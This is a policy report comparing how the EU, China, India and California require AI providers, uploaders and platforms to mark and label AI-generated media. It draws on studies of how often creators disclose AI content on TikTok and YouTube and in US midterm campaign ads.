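Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, deals with the private person's video through duties on platforms. It has extra rules for the biggest online services, which it calls very large online platforms and search engines. They must assess the systemic risks of their services, such as harm to elections and civic debate, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

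Article 35(1) lists measures these companies may choose, and point (k) covers deepfakes. A platform can use "prominent markings" on its interface so that users can distinguish realistic fake images, audio and video from authentic material. It can also give users an easy way to indicate such content, as YouTube and TikTok do in their upload forms.

The European Commission points out that this provision is broader than the AI Act's labelling duty in two ways. It covers fakes made with any tool, including ordinary editing software, and it is addressed to the platform that shows the content. It applies whether or not the uploader is a professional, so a platform that adopts the measure could label the private person's flood clip.

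But point (k) is optional, so a platform can argue that it controls the risk by other means, such as removing harmful fakes or reducing their reach. The obligation also concerns systemic risks, so a missing label on one flood video would hardly prove a breach. Article 35 doesn't apply to smaller platforms.

The AI Act requires providers to mark AI content, and platforms can use these marks to recognise the content and label it under the Digital Services Act. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge said in a Politico article on the new rules that providers will need to work with platforms to make the marks visible. His remark appears in Uuk's *The Watermarking Era* (2026), a newsletter issue from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. EU law still leaves platforms considerable freedom over whether to show the marks.

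### The Code of Practice

The four tests don't specify what an engineer should build, but providers can consult the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) drew up with the support of the Commission's AI Office. Its first section is for providers and its second for deployers.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duty applies whether or not a company signs. According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the Code's measures throughout the EU, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate, and different national authorities may assess those methods separately.

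#### Marks and detectors

Signatories to the Code must mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in containers such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. Signatories may also keep logs or fingerprints of their output, but not as a substitute for marks.

The requirement for text is the most controversial. A text watermark works by slightly influencing the model's choice of words, and when Anthropic announced one for future Claude models, critics objected that it would make the writing worse. According to Uuk, Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The Code exempts texts of up to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which is longer than a typical social media caption. Anthropic says that its watermark has no practical effect on quality and can't be traced to a person or a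 chat.

Bontcheva and colleagues also list what marking solutions have to withstand, including recompression, screenshots, cropping, mirroring, rotation and changes of file format. The list also covers the "analogue hole", in which someone plays a video on a screen and films it with another camera. Providers must also test resistance to attacks that remove a mark, or that copy or alter one to misrepresent where content came from. For example, someone could copy an AI mark onto real footage of police violence and then dismiss the footage as fake. All of these requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible, and the Code sets no figure for "low error rates". Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their own marks by their own methods, subject to review by the authorities.

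Other measures protect existing marks. If a user edits a marked picture with an AI tool, the tool's provider must make its best efforts to preserve the metadata. Signatories' terms of use must prohibit deliberately removing marks, and signatories may not offer tools designed to get around the marks. For open-source releases, a notice in the documentation is enough, though it does little to stop a determined user.

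Each mark needs a detector, which signatories must offer free of charge. Smaller providers may charge heavy users, but not journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or authorities. The detector must report whether it found metadata or a watermark, and the provider must delete the submitted file immediately after the check. A provider that replaces its detector must ensure the new one can still read old marks. If a provider closes down, it must give its detector to the authorities so that they can continue to check its output.

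Free detectors are of limited use to someone who doesn't know which one to try, and a platform that receives millions of uploads can't query a hundred companies about each. So signatories must adopt at least one way to connect their detectors by 2 February 2027. They can support a common method for sending queries to the right detector, build a shared detector with other companies, or put a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. If the flood clip had a signpost, a platform would read it and then make a single query. The Code also permits other solutions with comparable results.

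The Code's drafters didn't consider classifiers mature enough to satisfy Article 50(2), so classifiers are optional. Marking is therefore the only way to comply under the Code, which doesn't cover an unmarked file from a model run at home.

Under the Code, a signatory that runs a platform is only "encouraged" to preserve metadata marks on content that enters the platform. Meta, for example, signed the provider section, which commits it to mark the output of its own AI tools but doesn't oblige Instagram to keep or display another company's marks.

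#### The EU icon

Deployers who sign the second section must label deepfakes with an icon or an equivalent label built around the capital letters "AI". The Commission offers three free versions: one that adds "generated", one that adds "modified" and a basic one to which users can attach more information. Bontcheva and colleagues report that in user tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the designs with a clear text label better than the others. This is a reason to prefer the longer versions to the bare letters.

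Viewers must be able to recognise the label immediately, without clicking. On a video, it must appear at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals, because some people join late and others cut out clips. For audio-only content, the deployer normally adds a short spoken notice at the start.

The Code also requires the label to be embedded in the content or to appear to viewers to be on it. A news site that burns the icon into a corner of its flood video would comply, and the notice would remain if someone copied the file. YouTube's label for ordinary videos sits below the player, which seems not to meet this requirement, and a label in an Instagram post's description would be even less likely to meet it. The Code encourages platforms to offer the EU icon or an equivalent in their upload forms. If they did, professional users could meet the requirement without editing each video.

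#### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, according to the European Commission. Besides the companies already named, the providers include Anthropic, Mistral, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the video-avatar company Synthesia. The deployers include Lufthansa, the fashion house Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, many advertising agencies and a few news outlets.

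The list doesn't include xAI, the developer of Grok, or TikTok and its parent company ByteDance. It also omits the image generator Midjourney, the software company Adobe, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, and Luma. These companies may still mark their output, and Article 50 binds them if they offer systems in the EU. But they haven't committed to two layers of marking or to the February deadline for connecting detectors. A platform can find only the marks that its available detectors can read, so a few large providers outside the scheme could leave a considerable gap.

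### When the duties began

A law amending the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, instead of 2 August. The European Parliament (2026) approved it on 16 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. Systems launched on or after 2 August had to comply at once.

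The extension didn't apply to labels, so professional users have had to label new deepfakes since August. For four months, a news site had to label its flood video while the company that supplied the tool might not yet have had to mark it. Luma's lack of a machine-readable mark in the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues was therefore not necessarily a breach if its system had been on the market before August.

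The interval is now over, and providers that fail to mark AI-generated content risk fines, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The ban in the title, which also began on 2 December, covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It applies to systems intended for this purpose and to those that can readily do it and lack adequate safeguards. The EU prohibited these systems because a label would do little for the victims.

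Neither duty is retroactive. The European Commission doesn't require marks or labels on deepfakes made before 2 August 2026, so a news site that generated its flood video in July could apparently publish it in December without a label. The Commission does encourage professionals to label old deepfakes that they still distribute. But AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label if someone publishes it after 2 August, even if the AI wrote it earlier, unless an editor has reviewed it and taken responsibility for it. Files that older systems produced during the four-month extension may also lawfully lack a mark, and platforms that rely on marks will miss the unmarked ones for as long as people share them.

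## The case for platforms that must check: China, India and California

Under the EU's AI Act, a private person who makes a fake flood video for fun doesn't have to label it, and neither does an influencer or a news site that reposts it. A duty on the platform would cover all three posts, because it would apply to whatever the platform shows, whoever made it. The platform is also the last company to handle each upload before the audience sees it, including files from AI tools that add no mark and files that have lost theirs.

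The platform can also compare the uploader's answer about AI use with the file itself. Only the platform sees both, since the AI company never sees the answer and the uploader may not know that the file contains a signed record from that company. If the uploader chose "No" but the file has such a record, the platform can detect the contradiction automatically. When a thousand accounts post the same clip, the platform can match the copies by fingerprint and label them all if one still has its record intact.

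Regulators could test compliance with such a duty fairly easily. They could upload a hundred marked files and count how many get labelled, much as Rijsbosch and colleagues did on a smaller scale. Testing whether uploaders declare AI-generated content is far harder, because the regulator would first have to find out how each uploader made their video.

The Mozilla Foundation reached a similar view in an early report on ways to disclose AI content. It rated machine-readable marks as only "fair" protection against the harms of undisclosed AI content, and argued that the marks need accessible detection systems where people create content and where it spreads.

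China's rules also place duties on providers and uploaders, which give the platform something to check.

### China's duties before the upload

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and three other government bodies issued the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content on 7 March 2025. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025. The regulator's notice, *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), contains the official text and the regulator's answers to questions about it. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) is an unofficial English translation.

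The first three of the Measures' 14 short articles set out their legal basis, scope and definitions. The Measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes generated or synthesised with AI. They distinguish "explicit" labels, which people can perceive, from "implicit" labels, which are marks in the file's data.

Article 4 requires providers to add visible or audible labels if their service could confuse or mislead the public. This condition covers a wide range of services. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), the mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025, lists chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping, music generators and text-to-video tools as typical cases. If the provider lets users download or copy the output, the file itself must contain the label.

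The standard requires the label's text to include "AI" or its Chinese equivalent and a word for "generated" or "synthesised". On pictures and videos, the label must sit at an edge or corner, in characters at least 5% as high as the shortest side of the frame, which is 54 pixels for a 1080 by 1920 phone video. Videos must show the label at the start for at least two seconds. For audio, the provider can use a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI", though few listeners are likely to recognise it.

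A two-second label at the start of a video doesn't help people who see a later excerpt, so the hidden mark matters more to the platform. Article 5 requires providers to put one in the file's metadata. The Measures encourage providers to add a watermark too but don't require it. The Cyberspace Administration of China explains that watermarks in media files and hidden marks in text are still technically difficult or may raise companies' costs, and that it looked for low-cost methods. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, usually calls for both a watermark and metadata from signatories.

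#### What the metadata must contain

The standard defines a metadata field with "AIGC" in its name, an abbreviation of "AI-generated content". Inside it is a short string with seven entries:

| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if someone suspects that it is |
| ContentProducer | The name or code of the provider |
| ProduceID | The provider's unique number for this piece of content |
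| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the provider |
| ContentPropagator | The name or code of the platform |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for this piece of content |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the platform |

When the AI tool first writes the record, it also puts the provider's details in the platform entries. A platform that later publishes the file adds its own details. The file may hold only one such record, so the record apparently names the original provider and the latest platform but no platforms in between.

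Any platform can read this field without a special detector or a query to the provider, whereas the EU still has the problem of many separate detection tools. But the field's security is weak. Content Credentials always include a cryptographic signature, while the Chinese standard makes one optional, in the first reserved entry. Without a signature, anyone who can edit metadata can delete the record or write a false one into genuine footage.

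#### The user's duty and the route to unlabelled output

Article 10 requires users who publish AI-generated content on a platform to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. It has no exemption for private individuals or unrealistic content, so as worded it covers even a cartoon unicorn. YouTube, TikTok and Meta ask much less of their users.

The same article forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels and marks, or to supply tools or services for doing so. It also forbids harming others' lawful rights through improper labelling. This could cover someone who marks a rival's genuine video as AI-generated, although the article gives no examples.

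Article 9 lets a user ask the provider for output without a visible label. An advertising agency, for instance, may not want a notice in the corner of every shot while it is still editing. The provider may agree if its user agreement sets out the user's labelling duties and responsibility for use, and it must keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months. The metadata must remain, because Article 9 waives only the visible label. In its answers to questions, the Cyberspace Administration of China adds that the user must declare the content and attach a visible label before publishing it. The duty to add the visible label therefore moves from the provider to the user, and the logs provide a record in case the user ignores it.

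The Measures also require app stores to ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and to check their labelling documents (Article 7), and require providers to explain their labelling methods in their user agreements (Article 8). Labelling must follow mandatory standards such as GB 45438 (Article 11), and the documents for algorithm filings and security assessments must cover labelling (Article 12). Existing laws determine the penalties (Article 13). China's cybersecurity standards committee has issued six practice guidelines to support the Measures, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content*.

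### How a Chinese platform decides: Article 6

Article 6 tells platforms how to treat an upload. They must offer a labelling function, remind users to declare AI content, and then work through three questions in order:

1. *Does the metadata clearly identify the content as AI-generated?* If so, the platform must tell the public that the content **is** AI-generated. If it finds no hidden mark, it goes to the second question.
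2. *Has the user declared the content as AI-generated?* If so, the notice must tell the public that the content **may be** AI-generated. If not, the platform goes to the third question.
3. *Has the platform detected a visible label or other traces of AI generation?* If so, the notice must tell the public that the content is **suspected** of being AI-generated. If not, Article 6 requires no notice.

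In each of the first three cases, the notice must be conspicuous and appear around the published content. The article sets the content of the notice, but platforms can choose the wording. Platforms must also write the result and their own details into the file's metadata. The three values of the metadata's "Label" entry match the three notices.

The English translations differ slightly on the third question. In AGORA's version, the platform acts if it detects traces "and it can be identified" as suspected AI content, which reads like an extra condition. Another translation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has "it shall be identified". The Chinese text has no such condition. A platform that detects a visible label or other traces must treat the content as suspected AI content and add the notice.

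#### The flood video in all three branches

Suppose someone in China uses an AI video tool to make the flood clip and uploads the original file to Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. The file's metadata contains the value 1. Douyin must state that the video is AI-generated, whatever the uploader declares, because the metadata takes priority.

Now suppose the uploader first adds music in an editing app that discards the metadata, then declares that the clip is AI-generated. Douyin finds no hidden mark, so it tells viewers that the video may be AI-generated and writes the value 2 into the file.

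Finally, a friend records the clip from a screen and posts the recording without a declaration. The recording has lost the metadata but still shows the provider's "AI-generated" text in the corner of the opening frame. Douyin must tell viewers that it suspects the video is AI-generated, and it records the value 3. The notice would be the same if the text were missing but a classifier had detected something unnatural in the water. If the friend crops out the text and the classifier finds nothing, the clip appears without a notice.

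The footage is equally fake each time. The notices describe the platform's evidence. Viewers who don't know this could take "may be" to mean that the flood is partly real or that experts disagree about it.

It's also odd that a post gets only a "may be" label when its uploader admits to using AI. This is probably because the platform can't confirm the declaration, and people can falsely declare genuine footage to be AI-generated. But uploaders rarely have a reason to do this, and YouTube, TikTok and Instagram all apply an ordinary label based on a declaration alone. Caution makes more sense for the visible text in the corner, because anyone can type "AI-generated" onto a real video.

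China's most definite notice relies on the weakest evidence, metadata that the provider doesn't have to sign. Someone could write the value 1 into the metadata of genuine footage of an accident and get the platform to tell everyone that AI made it. Article 10 prohibits this forgery but doesn't help the platform detect it.

Article 6 also doesn't settle how platforms should label reposts. If another user downloads the honestly declared clip from Douyin and posts it elsewhere, the second platform finds a hidden mark with the value 2. That value doesn't *clearly* identify the clip as AI-generated, as the first question requires, but the second question applies only if there is no hidden mark. Presumably the second platform should repeat the "may be" notice.

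More seriously, it is unclear how hard a platform has to look for traces of AI generation. Article 6 requires it to check the metadata of uploads, but specifies no method for detecting such traces and sets no accuracy target. A platform with a poor classifier could follow every step and still miss most unmarked fakes.

### India: a declaration that the platform must verify

India's government amended its Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 February. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), a page on an Indian government information portal, gives the official notification number as G.S.R. 120(E). A draft of the amendments had appeared in October 2025, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026).

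India's amendments regulate "synthetically generated information". LatestLaws (2026) summarises this as sound, pictures and video that someone created or altered with AI and that appear authentic or indistinguishable from real people or events. The amendments exempt routine editing, accessibility tools, academic use and technical corrections made in good faith. India therefore leaves out text and obviously unreal images, such as a cartoon unicorn, both of which China includes.

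India's rules apply to *intermediaries*, which Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) describes as anyone who receives, stores or sends information on behalf of another person. This legal category can include online AI tools as well as social networks, so the rules contain duties for both AI providers and platforms.

Permitted synthetic content needs a clear visible label or, for audio, a spoken disclosure at the start (SCC Online, 2026). Where technically feasible, the file must also contain permanent metadata or similar provenance data, with a unique identifier or information about the tool that made the content. Intermediaries must not let users remove or hide the label or metadata. Some content remains illegal with or without a label, and intermediaries must not let people use their systems to generate it.

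India adds a stricter duty for "significant social media intermediaries". A 2021 government notification set the threshold for this group at five million registered users in India. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026), these platforms must require users to declare synthetic content, and must verify the declarations and make sure such content has a proper label.

India's approach is distinctive because platforms must verify the uploader's answer about whether AI was used. Under Article 6 of China's Measures, a user who falsely says that AI wasn't involved is in the same position as one who says nothing, and the platform looks for other signs. In India, if the uploader of the flood clip chooses "No", the platform can't use that answer to defend the missing label. It needs some technical means of testing the answer, whether or not the file contains a mark.

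A platform can expose a false answer much more easily than it can confirm a true one. If an uploader chooses "No" and the platform finds Content Credentials from an AI tool, the answer is probably false. If it finds none, the answer may still be false, and the platform can only run a classifier and decide how much risk to accept. India also requires a label that identifies the content as AI-generated, so a platform that only suspects the content is AI-generated has no obvious equivalent of China's third notice.

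### California: reading standard marks without guessing

California's AI Transparency Act puts no duty on uploaders. It began as Senate Bill 942, which Senator Josh Becker introduced and the legislature passed in 2024. That bill dealt with AI providers. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, added platforms, cameras and sites that host AI models, and delayed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Becker's office, gives the start date as one day too early.

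Two more bills became law on 30 September 2026, so many summaries of the Act are out of date. Until then, the provider duties applied only to AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and those providers had to offer users an optional visible label, as TechInformed reported in August. Senate Bill 1000, whose text CalMatters (2026) published, removed the threshold and the label requirement with immediate effect. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, regardless of how many people use it.

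Providers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, unless the alteration is minor, such as cropping or sharpening. The mark records the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. As far as technically feasible, it must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and work with recognised industry standards. Providers must also offer a free verification tool or direct users to a suitable one from another company.

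The legislature states in the law's findings that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust in where content comes from and in the authenticity of the people and institutions it depicts. This is probably why the legislature dropped the visible label. Platforms are now more important because California requires nobody else to show viewers anything.

#### What platforms must show from 2027

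The platform duties begin on 1 January 2027. They apply to public social media, file-sharing services, stand-alone search engines and messaging services that let people send content to more than 100 users at once, if the service had more than two million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months. The current version is in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), which reproduces the second of the September laws. Platforms must:

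- detect provenance data, meaning information about where content came from and how it has changed
- provide an interface that reliably indicates whether this data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI, or recorded by a camera or similar device
- name the AI system or device, where applicable, and let users inspect the data
- avoid knowingly stripping the data or a digital signature from content that people upload or download, as far as technically feasible.

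These duties cover only data that is compatible with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Content Credentials seem to qualify, although the law doesn't name them. A platform probably doesn't have to look for a company's private watermark if no such standard covers it. It also doesn't have to run a classifier or ask uploaders anything.

If the flood clip reaches Instagram with its Content Credentials intact, Instagram will have to indicate that AI made it and name the tool. If an editing app has removed the credentials, the Act doesn't require Instagram to label the clip, even if the picture contains an obvious AI error. The Act requires the interface to make the information "clearly and conspicuously available" but doesn't specify the notice's size or position, so a court may have to decide whether a small badge that opens a panel is enough.

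The ban on stripping credentials helps with reposts. Someone who downloads the clip from Instagram in 2027 should get a file that still contains them, so the next large platform can read them. Another provision goes further than the EU on freely available models. From the same date, sites that offer AI systems for download mustn't knowingly provide one that doesn't add the required marks. People can still get such a model elsewhere or switch off the marking themselves.

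California also plans to identify genuine recordings. Phones, cameras and voice recorders first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must add provenance data by default, where technically feasible. *AB 2713* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sums up the plan in three steps: label AI content "fake", label much real content "real", and display both labels prominently. If the plan works, platforms won't have to guess about most files without an AI mark, because ordinary phone videos will have a mark showing they are real. But people will keep using older phones for years, and their genuine videos will look the same to a platform as fakes that have lost their marks.

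Amendments to the bill in September 2025 narrowed the platform duty by removing several of the requirements for large platforms, according to a Senate analysis (California Legislature, *AB 853*, 2025). A year later, AB 2713 changed a provision that would have let platforms comply by offering content for download with its provenance data attached. Because copyright owners feared piracy, platforms may now offer the data alone, in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content.

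### General monitoring and over-labelling

The three systems make platforms act on very different evidence:

| What the platform has | China | India (large platforms) | California, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A readable standard mark | Notice that the content is AI-generated | AI label | Show what the mark records |
| Only the user's declaration | Notice that it may be AI-generated | AI label | No duty |
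| Only signs in the content itself | Notice that it is suspected | Must test the user's answer, and label if the content is synthetic | No duty |

The main objection to making platforms check for AI content is that they must inspect everything people post, although most of it breaks no rule. EU law forbids authorities to impose such a general monitoring obligation on platforms. Once a company has built a system that examines every video for signs of AI, a government can ask it to look for other things. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), a paper on the website of a technology industry association, cautions against unnecessary and disproportionate restrictions on freedom of expression. The paper is about the EU's Article 50, which doesn't require platforms to check, so the concern applies more strongly to India, where they must.

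China's labelling rules also raise a concern about traceability. The Cyberspace Administration of China says the Measures should help to establish both whether content is AI-generated and who generated it. The metadata identifies companies, not users, but a provider that keeps account records could use its unique content number to find the customer. Under Article 12, providers are also supposed to share labelling information more actively to support action against crime. California, by contrast, defines the data that platforms must display as information that nobody can reasonably link to a particular user.

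Platforms may also label too much, because a missing label can get them into legal trouble while a wrong one mostly hurts the person who posted the video. In India, platforms that fail to verify declarations risk losing their legal protection from liability for users' content, according to LatestLaws. But they keep this protection when they remove synthetic content in line with the rules, according to Outlook Business' *Meity Notifies IT Rules to Curb Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*. A cautious company will therefore label doubtful videos or take them down. The amendments add to this incentive by setting a three-hour deadline for removing flagged unlawful content, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026).

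A classifier that rarely flags genuine videos can still produce many wrong labels. Suppose a platform has a million videos without marks or declarations, 5% of them made by AI, and its classifier catches 80% of the AI videos and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. It will flag 40,000 videos correctly and 19,000 wrongly, so about a third of its "suspected" notices will be wrong. If AI made only 1% of the videos, the classifier would flag 8,000 correctly and 19,800 wrongly, and more than 70% of the notices would be wrong.

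In China's decision tree, the more AI videos the platform identifies from marks and declarations, the fewer are left for the third branch, and the larger the share of that branch's notices that are wrong. The platform can prevent this by raising the score at which its classifier flags a video, but it will then miss more of the remaining AI videos.

Defenders of a platform duty can reply that much of this objection concerns classifiers. A platform can read a metadata field without interpreting the video or judging its message. It already processes every upload to convert the file into its own format, and YouTube, TikTok and Instagram already look for marks without being legally required to. A rule requiring them to display the marks they find adds little surveillance.

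Labeling a post is also much less drastic than removing it. If a platform wrongly labels a genuine video, people can still watch it and the uploader can object. China's "suspected" wording at least makes clear that the platform could be wrong. But even a cautious notice can make viewers dismiss a witness's footage of a real flood or police beating.

A duty limited to checking for marks can still produce false labels. The California committee's analysis describes how someone can run a real picture through an AI system that adds a watermark but changes nothing else. A platform that reads the watermark correctly will then label the authentic picture as AI-generated. But this takes deliberate effort for each picture, while a classifier can mislabel the pictures of thousands of people who have done nothing unusual.

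California's narrow rule may also be easier to defend in court because it doesn't require platforms to decide whether a video is deceptive. A 2024 state law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes in the months before a vote, but legal proceedings have blocked its enforcement, according to the committee's analysis. However, the new rule does nothing about unmarked fakes, for which a check by the platform would be most useful.

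The case for making platforms read and display standard marks is therefore much stronger than the case for making them guess whether content is AI-generated. If a law requires guesses, it should at least give uploaders a way to contest them, which China's Measures do not. YouTube lets creators overrule its detection system by answering "No", but this would hardly satisfy India's requirement that platforms verify that answer. A platform can meet that requirement fairly only if its classifier is much better than the one in the example.

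## Whether uploaders declare

Studies have found that uploaders declared about 40% to 60% of the AI-generated videos on TikTok, and that the platform labelled very few of the rest. There is less evidence on Instagram and YouTube. All of these figures date from 2025, before YouTube introduced its own detection system and Instagram introduced its new penalties.

### Who applied the labels

Two of the counts come from the research organisation AI Forensics. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) examined the top 30 TikTok results for hashtags such as #trump, #health and #history, searching from Spain, Germany and Poland on 16 and 26 June 2025. They did the same on Instagram on 18 June. Two people judged each post from its images alone, without the caption or any label, so a creator's disclosure couldn't affect whether the post counted as AI-generated.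 About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, most of it photorealistic.

On Instagram they found only 13 such posts, too few for a reliable percentage, and three of them had a label. Meta also didn't require users to declare AI-generated still images at the time, so some of the other ten posts may not have broken any rule.

Use of TikTok's official label varied widely between countries. In Spain, 43% of the AI videos had it on the first date and 62% on the second, compared with 14% and 6% in Poland. TikTok's rule is the same in both countries, so creators' habits may differ, though a few prolific accounts could produce such a gap in samples of this size.

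The follow-up, *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), covers accounts that use AI tools to mass-produce posts. The researchers got TikTok to recommend AI videos to an account by watching such videos to the end and skipping everything else. They then monitored 354 of the accounts behind those videos from 13 August to 13 September 2025. If an account posted only AI content, they could classify all its posts without inspecting each one. This gave them a sample of about 25,000 posts, but only from heavy producers, and it included some cartoons that TikTok's rule doesn't cover.

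*Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft, uses a dataset of 6,039 YouTube Shorts and 6,276 TikToks found by searching for hashtags such as #ai and #aiart. All the videos were published since November 2023.

| Sample | Declared by creators | Labelled by the platform | No label or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues: TikTok search results, 16 June 2025 | About 42% | At most one video | 58% |
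| The same, 26 June 2025 | About 59% | At most one video | 41% |
| Stanusch and colleagues: TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI posts, August to September 2025 | 42% (30% with TikTok's label, 12% in the caption) | 1.4% | 55%, plus 1% that TikTok had internally marked as not AI |
| Kuipers: TikToks with AI hashtags | 35% | 1.5% | 63% without an official label |
| Kuipers: YouTube Shorts with AI hashtags | 52%, together with YouTube's own labels | Not shown separately | 48% without an official label |

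The creators in Kuipers's dataset were hardly hiding anything, since they had all attached an AI hashtag. TikTok accepts a clear caption as a declaration, so some of the 63% had arguably complied. Others had nothing to declare, because about 23% of the TikToks Kuipers later examined were not AI-generated, and many of those were tutorials about AI tools. Even so, the figures suggest that many people who leave the official switch off aren't trying to deceive anyone.

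Most of the mass producers evidently knew how to declare AI content. Among the accounts that AI Forensics checked for consistency, 38 labelled all their posts, 229 labelled some and 112 labelled none. The busiest account uploaded 374 videos in a month, and at that pace a setting is easy to forget. Kuipers found eight creators who were active on both YouTube and TikTok, one of whom had labels on almost all their Shorts and almost none of their TikToks.

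TikTok has said that 1.3 billion of its posts carry an AI label, so uploaders' declarations have produced a very large number of labels. In 2025, nearly all AI labels on TikTok came from these declarations. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that by August 2026 platforms were applying a larger share of the labels.

Uploaders seem least likely to declare AI use on the posts where a declaration is most needed. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a study by Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos of five years of posts on X that had received Community Notes. About 11% of the notes referred to AI-generated content, but only 1% of the posts mentioned AI in their captions. People who post misleading content have little reason to disclose that it is AI-generated.

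### Campaign videos in the 2026 US midterms

Political campaigns employ professionals who know when they have used AI, but most of the AI-made ads in the 2026 midterm elections didn't disclose it. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) lists 164 ads that the academic project had identified by 4 September as generated or enhanced with AI, and 69% of them had no disclaimer about AI. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) puts the tally at 220 by October. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI videos still had no disclosure.

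In September, the ads without a disclaimer also accounted for 78% of the spending, which works out to about 60% more per ad than campaigns spent on ads with one.

The project found the ads through news reports, its own viewing and searches for AI disclaimers. Searching for disclaimers finds only ads that have them, so the true share of ads without disclaimers is probably higher. The figures also aren't a direct count of undeclared uploads, because they include ads on broadcast and internet-connected television, and a video with no disclaimer of its own may still have carried a platform's label online.

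Many of these advertisers may have had no legal duty to disclose. No federal rule requires a disclaimer when a political ad uses AI. By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media that applied to political ads, most commonly disclaimer rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Franz and Ridout, two of the project's directors, link the missing disclosures to this patchwork of state laws in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026).

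The Texas Tribune (2026) describes two videos that show how poorly labels can match the need for them. The parody channel Diaper Diplomacy's video of Donald Trump as a baby, which nobody would take for real, carried YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" notice. Senator John Cornyn's more sophisticated AI video, which mocked Representative Wesley Hunt as a "show dog", had no disclosure.

### Creators who misjudge the rule

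The baby video is typical of YouTube, where creators, the platform or both seem to label many videos that the rules exempt. Kuipers checked 308 videos from each platform, half of them labelled, against the platforms' written policies. Two people coded the first part of the sample and agreed fairly well, and one of them then coded the rest.

On YouTube, only 49 of the 154 labelled Shorts needed a label. Nearly all the others were clearly unrealistic and therefore exempt. YouTube doesn't show who applied a label, so Kuipers couldn't tell whether creators had misread the policy or automatic systems had labelled videos without applying it. On TikTok, 151 of the 154 labelled videos needed their labels.

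Missing labels were common on both platforms. Kuipers judged that 29 of the 154 unlabelled Shorts and 74 of the 154 unlabelled TikToks should have had one. *Coverage*, the share of content needing a label that has one, was about 65% on YouTube and 54% on TikTok when the sample is weighted to match the full dataset. The unweighted figures are 63% and 67%, but the TikTok figure is too high because labelled videos made up half of the TikTok sample and only 37% of the TikToks in the full dataset.

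The TikTok result also depends on how one reads the platform's rule. Kuipers counted clearly unrealistic videos as needing a label, and these made up about 85% of the 74 videos missing one. But TikTok's guidelines from the same period, as quoted by Stanusch and colleagues, require labels for "realistic-appearing scenes or people". If the rule covers only those, about 11 of the 74 videos broke it. Kuipers arrived at the broader reading from the platform's documentation, so creators can hardly be expected to agree on which videos need a label.

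Some of the remaining omissions were more serious. They included altered footage of real events, realistic scenes with invented people, and celebrities shown doing things they had never done. Many of the celebrity videos looked animated, so their creators might reasonably have thought the exemption for unrealistic content covered them.

In the June study by AI Forensics, 53% of the TikTok videos made entirely with AI imagery had a label or disclosure, compared with 17% of those that combined AI and ordinary footage. A creator who adds two generated clips to a real video may not think of the result as AI content.

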